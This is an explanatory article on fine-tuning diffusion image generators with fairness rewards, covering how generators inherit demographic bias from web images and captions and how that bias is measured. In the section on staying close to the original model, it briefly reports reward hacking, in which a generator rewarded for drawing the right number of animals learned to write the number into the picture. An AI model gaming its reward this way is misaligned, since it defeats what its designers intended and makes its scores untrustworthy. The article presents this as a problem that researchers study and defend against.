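# Fairness rewards for correcting the biases that image generators inherit from web data

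## How is an image generator trained with a reward?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its makers train it on a very large collection of captioned images from the web, and it reproduces the skews in that collection, so a user who repeatedly asks for a dentist may get mostly dentists with light skin. One remedy is a fairness reward, a number that rises as the proportions of different groups of people in the model's images approach chosen targets. Engineers train the model further ("fine-tune" it) to raise this number. Researchers developed this training method for other goals, such as making pictures more attractive or getting the right number of objects into them, and fairness researchers adopted it with few changes.

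### Pretraining copies the data

Most generators in this literature are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the prompt as its guide, until a picture remains. Training runs the other way. Take an image $x$ with its caption $c$, draw some noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two so that a share $s$ of the result is noise:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x + s\,\epsilon$$

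The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $s$ and the caption, and has to predict $\epsilon - x$, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise and values of $s$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s, c) - (\epsilon - x)\rVert^2$$

A sampler draws a new picture by starting from pure noise at $s=1$ and following the predicted directions back to $s=0$. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that many of the experiments use, does this in 40 steps by default. This method is called flow matching. Older models mix in the noise by a different formula, but the idea is the same, and the term "diffusion model" covers both.

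Pretraining aims to produce samples that resemble the training data as closely as possible (Black, 2023, *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*). The loss doesn't account for what anyone wants the picture for. If nine in ten training images captioned "dentist" show a light-skinned person, a model that draws light-skinned dentists nine times in ten fits the data better than one that draws them half the time, so pretraining pushes the model towards the nine-in-ten rate. Prompting gets around this only where captions have taught the model the right words. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, chose file size as a test case because photo captions hardly ever give the size in kilobytes, so users can't request a small file through a prompt.

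### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains the image generator to earn a high score instead of to match the data. A scorer gives each finished image $x_0$ a reward $r(x_0, c)$, and training tries to raise the average reward. This requires knowing how to change the network's weights to make high-reward images more likely. The probability of a finished image can't be computed in practice, because it sums over every path the model could have taken from noise to that image. The probability of a single denoising step is much easier to compute. In the classic samplers, the network predicts a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size, so the Gaussian formula gives the probability of any particular next image.

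Black and colleagues therefore treated each step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next, less noisy image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scorer sees the finished picture. Reinforcement learning calls the rule that picks actions a policy, and here the policy is the denoising step itself, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$. The direction in which to move the weights is then the policy gradient:

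$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the change in weights that would make one step of one image's path more likely. The advantage $A$ is the image's reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the path more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

This formula uses only the reward's value, so it doesn't matter how the scorer works inside. The reward can come from a file-size check, an object detector or a program that counts the labels assigned by an attribute classifier (a model that labels the perceived gender, race, age or skin tone of a person in an image). Because the same reward applies to the whole path, the early steps that fix the layout and the late steps that fix the texture get identical credit. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu,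 He and Li, 2026) lists this among the method's main problems.

The choice of baseline matters in practice. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation for every prompt, which was feasible with at most 398 prompts. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, a study from the company Pinterest, had millions of prompts and normalised over each training batch instead. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training, generates a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

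$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of image $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without it and saves the memory.

Generating images is slow, so engineers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first of those steps the images come from a slightly outdated model. The update corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ between the new and the old model's probability for a step, and it maximises a clipped quantity:

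$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

A good step stops contributing to the update once it is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, and a bad step does so once it is less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely. Black and colleagues needed a very narrow range, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

### One update with four images

In a small example with invented numbers, the model draws four images for "a portrait of a judge" and a scorer gives them 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.

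A single pixel value at the first denoising step can illustrate how the weights change. If all four images start from the same noise, the model predicts a mean of 0.50 for that pixel in each of them. The sampler then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the pixel takes a different value in each image.

| Image | Reward | Advantage | Pixel after the step | Ratio $\rho$ after one update |
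|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1.065 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 1.031 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −1.4 | 0.40 | 0.935 |

For a bell curve, the gradient with respect to the mean is the advantage times the distance from the mean, divided by the variance. Averaged over the four images, this is 0.065 / 0.01 = 6.5, so a step size of 0.001 moves the predicted mean from 0.50 to 0.5065. This is closer to the value that the best image got through random noise and further from the value that the worst image got.

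Image 2 scored above average but became less likely, and image 3 scored below average but became more likely, because the larger advantages of images 1 and 4 outweighed theirs. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, images 1 and 4 are now outside the clipping range and don't contribute to the next gradient step, so images 2 and 3 move the mean back by about 0.0005. A real update does this for every value in the image and for many steps at once. It changes shared weights rather than the mean itself, so it also affects other prompts.

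### Giving a deterministic sampler some noise

All of this needs chance in the sampler, and flow-matching models normally have none after the starting noise. Each step then follows with certainty from the one before, so there is no spread of outcomes to compare and no convenient probability to put into $\rho$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise at every step together with a correction:

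$$x_{\text{next}} = x_s + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{2s}\big(x_s + (1-s)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta s + \sigma_s\sqrt{|\Delta s|}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\Delta s$ is negative, since the share of noise falls. The term in $\sigma_s^2$ keeps the added noise from building up and spoiling the image. With this term, the images at every noise level have the same distribution as under the original sampler, and the match is exact for infinitely small steps. Each step also follows a bell curve again. At 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could not tell the noisy sampler's images from the deterministic sampler's by eye.

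The amount of added noise has to be tuned. Training was slow with too little noise because the images in a group were too similar, while too much noise ruined the images and all rewards fell to zero. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 images. They also cut the sampler to 10 steps during training and kept 40 for actual use, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images have blurred details and drifting colours, but GRPO only depends on which of them are better than the others.

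The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a model draws the right objects in the right number, colour and place. It also raised the model's accuracy at writing requested text in images from 59% to 92%.

### Staying close to the original model

A reward only approximates what its designers want, so training can raise the reward without producing the intended result, a problem called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Black and colleagues rewarded their model for showing the right number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

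The usual defence is a KL penalty, which penalizes the fine-tuned model for moving its output distribution away from the original model's. The distance between the two distributions of finished images is as hard to compute as the probability of a finished image. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) proved in *DPOK* that this distance is at most the sum of the distances at the individual steps, and they penalized that sum instead. When each step's distribution is a bell curve, the distance at that step is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, times a known factor, so computing it takes little more than running the original model alongside. Zhang and colleagues pursued the same goal by mixing some of the original pretraining loss into the fine-tuning.

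Researchers have disagreed about whether the penalty does anything that stopping training early would not. Black and colleagues left it out, citing evidence from language models that the two might be equivalent, and picked by hand the last version of the model before its pictures began to deteriorate. Experiments by Liu and colleagues support using the penalty. Their model reached 95% on GenEval with or without it, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Training with the penalty took longer. When the reward was a predictor of human preference, dropping the penalty did not reduce image quality, but it made different random seeds give nearly the same picture. Some over-optimisation still occurred on certain prompts, and these results all come from a single base model.

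Most experiments also limit which weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 32, the rank that Liu and colleagues used, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of a million. LoRA restricts the form of the change but not its size, so it does not replace the KL penalty.

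### Two other ways to use a reward

Policy gradients are one of three families of reward fine-tuning that Zhang and colleagues distinguish. Another trains the model on its own samples, favoring those with high rewards. The simplest version generates many images, keeps those that score above a threshold and runs ordinary training on them. A softer version keeps them all and weights each by its reward. This approach needs almost no new code and works with any reward. But it treats the finished image as a single decision, ignoring the steps that led to it, and its loss only approximates the goal of maximizing the reward. Fan and colleagues add that when the samples all come from the original model, training can only imitate what that model already produces.

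The remaining family of methods sends the gradient backwards through the scorer and then through the denoising steps into the weights. The gradient is far more informative than a single number because it indicates which pixels to change. The reward must be differentiable, so it can use a classifier's probabilities but not a count of hard labels. These methods also take a lot of memory because the computer has to keep every step the gradient passes through, which is partly why Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients.

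Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 with all three methods on the same 1.5 million prompts. The reward was ImageReward, which predicts human preference. Before this training, the model scored 0.17.

| Method | Use of the reward | Hours to converge | ImageReward | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | trains on the best samples | 5.5 (diverged) | 0.34 | 5 |
| Reward-weighted | weights samples by reward | 33.8 | 0.44 | 2 |
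| ReFL | backpropagation | 6.9 | 1.29 | 4 |
| DRaFT | backpropagation | 8.4 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | policy gradient | 12.1 | 0.85 | 1 |

ReFL has by far the highest reward, but people ranked it nearly last. Its images had filled up with excess detail and fine-grained noise, which raised the reward but put raters off. The winning method is the team's own, so the ranking calls for some caution. Liu and colleagues ran a tighter comparison in which only the update rule differed. GRPO beat reward weighting, training on the best image of each group, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse image.

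### From 2023 to 2026

Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee first improved a diffusion model with a policy gradient in January 2023. As Black and colleagues point out, their only reward came from a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, so the aim was still to match the data. In May 2023 two independent papers applied the method to large text-to-image models, with rewards for goals other than matching the data. Black and colleagues tested their version, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), on Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly with prompts about animals. Fan and colleagues used nearly the same gradient in DPOK but added the KL penalty, and they mainly trained a separate model for each prompt. Both methods have since been superseded, but Flow-GRPO still uses their formulation of denoising as a chain of decisions. Flow-GRPO had drawn more than 200 follow-up papers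 by the time Liu, He and Li wrote their survey.

GRPO is also used to train large released models. Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image were both trained with *Flow-GRPO*, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that earlier methods had mostly been shown to work with LoRA. They trained with GRPO at full scale, using separate rewards for prompt following, aesthetics and portraits. Samplers usually amplify the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which mixes a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. In early work, Black and colleagues found it essential to train on the mixed prediction. But Xu and colleagues found that doing so made training unstable and eventually ruined the images, so they apply guidance when generating samples and leave it out of the update.

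The main rival drops step probabilities altogether. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, generate a group of images with any sampler they like and convert the rewards into a value $r$ between 0 and 1. They then add noise to the finished images, as in pretraining, and minimise

$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the usual target, $v^+$ is the old model's prediction plus a multiple of the change made so far, and $v^-$ is the old prediction minus that change. Good images attract the model and bad ones repel it. The bad ones are indispensable: with good images alone, training collapsed. Zheng and colleagues reached 98% on GenEval within 1,000 steps, where Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 for 95%, and they put the gain in efficiency at up to 25 times. A related method, advantage-weighted matching, multiplies the ordinary pretraining loss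 by the advantage. It matches Flow-GRPO's scores 8 to 24 times faster, by the figures that *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects.

Recent fairness work nonetheless still uses GRPO. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, start from the Flow-GRPO setup, including its KL penalty, and apply it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They mainly change how the method computes advantages from a group of images and their scores.

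## How do image generators inherit bias from web images and captions?

Image generators pick up bias from web data during pretraining, before a fairness reward is applied to correct it. Web images show some groups more often than others, and their captions mention some traits more often than others. The text encoder, which converts the prompt into input for the image generator, has its own biases, and the sampler can strengthen them.

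### Who appears in the images

The early Stable Diffusion models learned from LAION-5B, a list of several billion web images with their alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to a picture. LAION-400M is a smaller, similar collection. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people across the whole collection. A detector found 107.5 million images containing about 200 million people who appeared large enough to label. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of these people, and the team trained classifiers mainly on the labels on which all three agreed.

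Men make up about 42% of the detected people and women 35%. The rest had no clear gender, or the detector had put several people in one box. White people make up about 28%, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race in more than half of the cases, so white people are more than half of those it could label. The race labels are rough, since two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.65 and with the classifier at 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

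The images also come mostly from a few countries. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used a language model to find place names in English captions from three large collections, for 20 common things such as houses and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could locate, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. This is partly due to language, since South America's share is 26.4% in Spanish captions.

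### Which words go with which people

A ratio of 42 to 35 is far too mild to explain why a model draws nearly every programmer as a man. The stronger skews are in the words that accompany images of different groups. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) collected 1.83 million LAION-5B images covering about 150 occupations. Women were rarer in science and engineering and more common in the arts and caregiving, and only about 5% of the occupations were close to balanced. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for 63 words related to crime. In the matching images, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection, and the share of Black people was 51% higher. The share of Middle Eastern people was three times as high, and the share of white people was 22% lower.

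Captions also leave out traits more often for some groups than for others. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), people who described photos in English, Dutch and German often called non-white people "black" or "Asian", but hardly ever mentioned that someone was white except to contrast that person with another in the same picture. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found a similar pattern for gender in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. In LAION, captions state the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male mechanics.

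A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles captions that don't state gender. Suppose that 20 of every 100 mechanics in the data are women, and that captions state the gender of about 14 of these women but only 24 of the 80 men. That leaves about 6 women and 56 men with gender-free captions, so women make up only about 10% of this group, half their share in the data as a whole. A model that fitted the data perfectly could then draw women about a tenth of the time in response to the neutral prompt.

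### How much simple counting predicts

Girrbach and colleagues also tested how closely a model's bias follows these pairings. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", they selected the LAION-400M images that had the word in the caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share with women. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with phrases such as "a picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per word, and calculated the same share. In a linear fit, the share in LAION-400M explained 63% to 64% of the variation between words in the share in generated images. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test images.

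The paper summarises this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from the data. That figure measures how well a straight line fits, not how much of the bias the data cause. The line would fit just as well if a model doubled every skew in its data, so the result can't show whether models exaggerate. LAION-400M is also only a stand-in for the training data, since both Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B. A more flexible curve improved the prediction by only one to three points. Some of the unpredicted bias may come from indirect links, where a word often appears next to another word that has a gender skew. The same test for race was inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with non-white people.

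### What the text encoder absorbs

A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the denoising network works from that embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's contribution to bias from LAION's.

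CLIP associates some jobs with gender. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) compared CLIP's embeddings of photos of medical professionals with its embeddings of job titles. Photos of men matched "doctor" better than photos of women did, by 0.02 on average, and matched "nurse" worse, by 0.061. CLIP also treats white as the default race. In *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), about half of the white faces in two photo collections, and a third of those in another, matched "a photo of a person" better than "a photo of a white person". Black and Asian faces matched the caption that named their race better.

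These associations correlate with bias in the generated pictures. *LightFair* (2025) measured whether CLIP placed each of 80 job titles closer to images of men or of women, then generated 500 pictures per job. The larger the difference in distance, the stronger the gender bias in the pictures. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the encoder causes the bias, because the denoising network learned from similar captions and could have picked up the same associations by itself. Retraining only the encoder reduces the bias, which is better evidence. *LightFair* also concluded that the denoising network amplifies the encoder's bias, but this rests on six occupations and compares distances between texts with distances between images, which may not be on the same scale.

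Many newer generators use a large language model to process the prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these with four generators that use older encoders, on 1,024 prompts. The newer type followed prompts better but was more skewed, and Qwen-Image was the most skewed. The models also differ in size and training data, so the language model may not be the reason. The team separately tested the system prompt, a built-in instruction on how the language model should interpret the user's text. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the embeddings. But Qwen-Image's overall bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, only fell from 0.902 to 0.890, so most of the skew must come from elsewhere.

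### What denoising and guidance add

Classifier-free guidance can make pictures more stereotyped, because it exaggerates the difference between the predictions made with the prompt $c$ and without it:

$$\tilde v = v(c) + w\,\big(v(c) - v(\varnothing)\big)$$

Classifier-free guidance favours images roughly in proportion to $p(x \mid c)^{1+w} / p(x)^{w}$. Suppose a model draws men 80% of the time with the prompt and 50% of the time without it. With $w = 1$, men get a weight of $0.8^2/0.5 = 1.28$ and women $0.2^2/0.5 = 0.08$, so 94% of the pictures show men. Real samplers follow this formula only loosely. At Stable Diffusion's usual guidance strength, the formula would predict almost no women in this example, but real skews are often milder.

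Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, measured how sampler settings affect bias in small models whose training data had a known bias. In one dataset, most digits of each kind had the same background colour. In another, nearly all the young faces were female and nearly all the old ones male. The output was more biased than the data under strong guidance, and less biased under weak guidance with few denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding steps raised the share of men in images for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" from 94.9% to 98.7%. A score for image quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped growing. This is only one occupation, but it means that two audits of the same model can disagree because of their sampler settings.

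### Do models amplify the bias or reflect it?

Friedrich and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its training images and found that the model amplified the gender bias for 56% of occupations, matched it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Such frequent amplification is odd because training rewards a model for matching its data. Seshadri and colleagues argue that most of the apparent amplification comes from a flawed comparison.

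They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations and four neutral prompts, and compared them with training images whose captions mention the occupation. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

so it is positive when the generated images are further from an even split. In their example of engineers, 25% of the training images show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, which gives an amplification of 15 points. But among the training images whose captions don't state gender, the share of women is also 10%. Compared with those, the model amplifies nothing.

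The average over all occupations shrinks in the same way as the captions and prompts become more alike. These are the figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions used | Prompts used | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | neutral | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't state gender | neutral | 8.66 |
| Only those worded most like the prompt | neutral | 6.76 |
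| Both restrictions | neutral | 4.35 |
| All that mention the occupation | the captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Only those that don't state gender | the captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure makes the model look better than it should, because more than half of the captions state the gender and the model only has to follow them. The 2.05 figure is fairer because the model has to choose the gender. Neutral prompts also still show some amplification. Even with both restrictions, it is 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", though for two of the other three prompts it is small enough to be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations where the skew changed direction between the data and the output. On this evidence, the model mostly reflects the bias in its data and adds a little, plausibly because of guidance.

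When a prompt for "an engineer" produces nine men out of ten, the choice of remedy depends partly on the cause of the skew. If captions cause much of it, rewriting them might reduce it, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Some developers already train on machine-written captions, though for other reasons. In tests reported in the open training recipe *i1* (2026), training with five such captions per image made the model follow prompts better.

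### Newer models are not reliably fairer

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared the share of women in images from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US workforce statistics. The study covered 20 occupations, using five neutral prompt wordings for each and generating 20 images per wording from each model, 8,000 images in all.

| Model | Images showing men | Gap in women's share, all 20 jobs (points) | Gap in ten mostly female jobs (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
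|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 28.9 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 32.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 29.1 |

According to the abstract, the models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average. The 46-point gap is SDXL's average for the ten mostly female jobs, and across all 20 jobs the models' average gaps range from 20 to 31 points. Some individual gaps are much larger. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those SDXL generated, and they are 48% of scientists but 1% to 18% of those the four models generated.

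SDXL has the strongest skew on every measure in the table. SD 3 Medium draws more women than the older models, but it is no closer to an even split than SD 1.5. The increase is mainly in jobs that women mostly do, while 98% of its pilots are male, up from 80–88% in the earlier models. The share of people who look white also rose, from 56.7% in SD 1.5 to 62.0% in SD 3 Medium.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the male majority. Gupta and Brown generated all their images at 512 by 512 pixels, although Stability AI built SDXL and SD 3 Medium for 1024 by 1024. They also checked the automatic gender labels on only 50 images, and 48 of the labels were correct. They compared the models' images with the workforce instead of the training data, so the gaps they found don't show amplification in Seshadri's sense. The gaps also don't show whether workforce shares are the right goal.

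The skew extends beyond job titles. When Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) added "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist, the share of men rose from 65% to 95% (*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*). Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested five generators on 3,217 neutral prompts about activities, objects, places and jobs, and found women mostly in scenes of care and men in technical or physical work (*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*).

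### Why not fix the data?

One remedy is to balance the training images before pretraining, but the balance has to hold for each word separately. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women could still show mostly men as engineers and mostly women as nurses. If 10% of the engineers are women, reaching equal shares by deleting images means deleting 80% of the engineers. Each deleted image also has other words in its caption, so balancing "engineer" can unbalance "office". Balancing race and gender together leaves even fewer images, and many combinations have hardly any to start with.

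Balancing also requires labels for everyone in the collection. The LAION-400M audit processed about 200 million detected people to get these labels, but ended up without a race label for more than half of them.

Developers could fill the gaps with generated images instead of deleting real ones, but this can introduce a new bias. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024), models trained on a mixture of real and partly generated images learned to use traces of the generator as a clue to gender. They predicted "woman" much more often for edited test images than for the originals, although both sets had the same ratio of men to women.

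Even a perfectly balanced collection of training images would not remove the biases of a text encoder that someone else trained on other data, and the developer would have to pretrain the generator to benefit from it. Fine-tuning with a fairness reward also takes computing time, and it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) makes this point about training-based methods in general. But fine-tuning starts from the finished model and needs labels only for the images that the model generates during training.

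## How is the bias measured?

In most studies, researchers write neutral prompts, generate many images for each, run an attribute classifier on every image, calculate each group's share and combine the shares into a score. Different choices at these steps can lead two studies to rank the same models in opposite orders.

### From prompts to group shares

A model's bias score depends on the prompts used to measure it, and even the wording of a neutral prompt can change the result substantially. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label the gender of about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 54.8% of the images for "A photo with the face of a person" but only 18.6% for "A photo with the face of an individual". Naming an occupation can reverse the skew. Onoda and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev produced 91% women for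 a sample of prompts about "a person" but 65% men for 200 occupations.

The number of images per prompt varies too. Onoda and colleagues generated 16 for each occupation, while Teo and colleagues used batches of 400. Nearly all studies label the images with a classifier rather than with human labelers, because a comparison of several models can involve tens of thousands of images and a fairness reward requires new labels at every training step. The classifier usually assigns each image to the most likely group, and some classifiers skip images in which they find no face.

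### Three scores for the same shares

Suppose the classifier sorts a model's images into $K = 5$ groups, with shares $p_k$ of 70%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, where $p_k$ is the share of group $k$. Equal shares would be $1/K$ each, or 20%.

The parity distance is the straight-line distance between the actual shares and equal shares:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

The differences are 0.5, −0.1, −0.1, −0.15 and −0.15. Their squares add up to 0.315, so the parity distance is about 0.56. A distance of zero means perfect balance. The largest possible value is 0.71 for two groups and 0.89 for five, so distances are hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of groups. Zhang and colleagues call this measure statistical parity and use its negative as their reward.

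The Fairness Score, which Onoda and colleagues take from *FairImagen* (2025), runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means equal shares:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \left|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right|}{2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)}$$

Half the sum in the numerator is the share of images that would have to change group to reach balance. In the example, this is 50%. In the worst case, where every image shows the same group, it is 80%, so the score is 1 − 50/80 = 0.375.

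Normalised entropy measures how unpredictable the group of the next image is:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

It also runs from 0, when all images show one group, to 1, when the shares are equal. In the example it is 1.010/1.609, or about 0.63. The three measures don't always agree on which of two models is more biased:

| Shares of the five groups (%) | Parity distance | Fairness Score | Normalised entropy |
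|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 70, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.63 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 0.57 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy because it reacts strongly when a rare group disappears. For example, if a group's last 5% of images shifts to another rare group, the Fairness Score stays at 0.375 while the entropy falls from 0.63 to 0.58. But entropy stays high when a model is otherwise close to balance. A model that never draws one of the five groups and splits its images evenly among the rest still gets 0.86. With two genders, a 70:30 split has an entropy of 0.88 but a Fairness Score of only 0.6.

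### Small samples look biased

Even a perfectly balanced generator rarely produces perfectly balanced images. With four equally likely groups, 16 images split exactly four ways only about 1.5% of the time. Every other outcome has a parity distance above zero, so chance always pushes the average up. If $D$ is the model's true parity distance and $\hat D$ the distance in a sample of $n$ images, then

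$$\mathbb{E}[\hat D^2] = D^2 + \frac{1 - \tfrac{1}{K} - D^2}{n}$$

For a balanced generator, $D$ is zero and the expected squared distance is $(1 - 1/K)/n$. Zhang and colleagues compute their reward from 16 images in four skin-tone classes, which gives 0.75/16 = 0.047. The square root is about 0.22, which is roughly the distance to expect from an unbiased model. Small samples also make balanced generators look biased on other scores. With 16 images and five groups, a balanced generator would have an average Fairness Score of about 0.75.

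The biases that researchers have found are too large for chance to explain. On the test prompts of Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 had parity distances between 0.556 and 0.578. Chance adds little to distances this large. In the five-group example, a sample of 16 images would raise the distance from 0.56 to about 0.59. The error grows as a model approaches balance, so successful fine-tuning looks less successful than it is. A drop from 0.56 to 0 would appear as a drop from 0.59 to 0.22. With four groups, reducing the chance level to 0.05 takes 300 images per prompt.

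### Pooling can hide opposite skews

Pooling the images from many prompts before computing the shares also reduces the sampling error and takes less computation. Onoda and colleagues pool 16 images for each of 200 occupations, or 3,200 images in total. With five groups, this lowers the chance level of the parity distance to about 0.016.

But pooling lets opposite skews cancel out, just as they can in a training set. If all the engineers are male and all the nurses are female, the pooled score can be perfect even though each prompt on its own has the worst possible score.

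FLUX.1-dev draws many occupations as all male or all female, but its pooled share of 65% men across the 200 occupations suggests only a moderate skew. The 16 images included both genders for only 52% of the occupations. If the model had drawn men 65% of the time for every occupation, more than 99% of the batches would have included both. The same goes for race. A balanced generator would show all five of Onoda and colleagues' racial groups in 86% of 16-image batches, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so in 9%.

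Scoring each attribute separately can hide skews too. A set with equal numbers of white men and Black women is balanced by gender and, if these are the only two racial groups, by race, but it contains no Black men or white women. Onoda and colleagues therefore also count the ten combinations of race and gender. This needs more images, because even a balanced generator produces all ten combinations in only 7% of 16-image batches.

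### HoloFair's audit of eight models

The HoloFair benchmark tests whether a model stays balanced when a prompt describes someone's character or status. Its 300 neutral prompts ask for a person in various styles and settings. Another 450 prompts add one of nine words: aggressive, compassionate, gentle, intelligent, poor, professional, successful, trustworthy or unprofessional. Chen and colleagues took the words from a social psychology theory that people judge others mainly by warmth and competence. With 20 images per prompt, each model produces 6,000 neutral images and 1,000 for each word.

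The benchmark calculates the normalised entropy of gender, age and race, and takes the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), once for the neutral prompts and once for each word. A geometric mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a good gender balance can't make up for a bad racial one. The 10th percentile of the nine word scores serves as a nearly worst case. The final index, MGBI (Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index), is the geometric mean of the neutral score and this percentile. A higher index means less bias, despite its name.

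| Model | Neutral prompts | Nearly worst word | MGBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.678 |
| Show-o | 0.701 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| Bagel | 0.615 | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| SANA-1.5 | 0.782 | 0.382 | 0.547 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.748 | 0.369 | 0.526 |
| Harmon | 0.532 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| SDXL | 0.819 | 0.287 | 0.484 |
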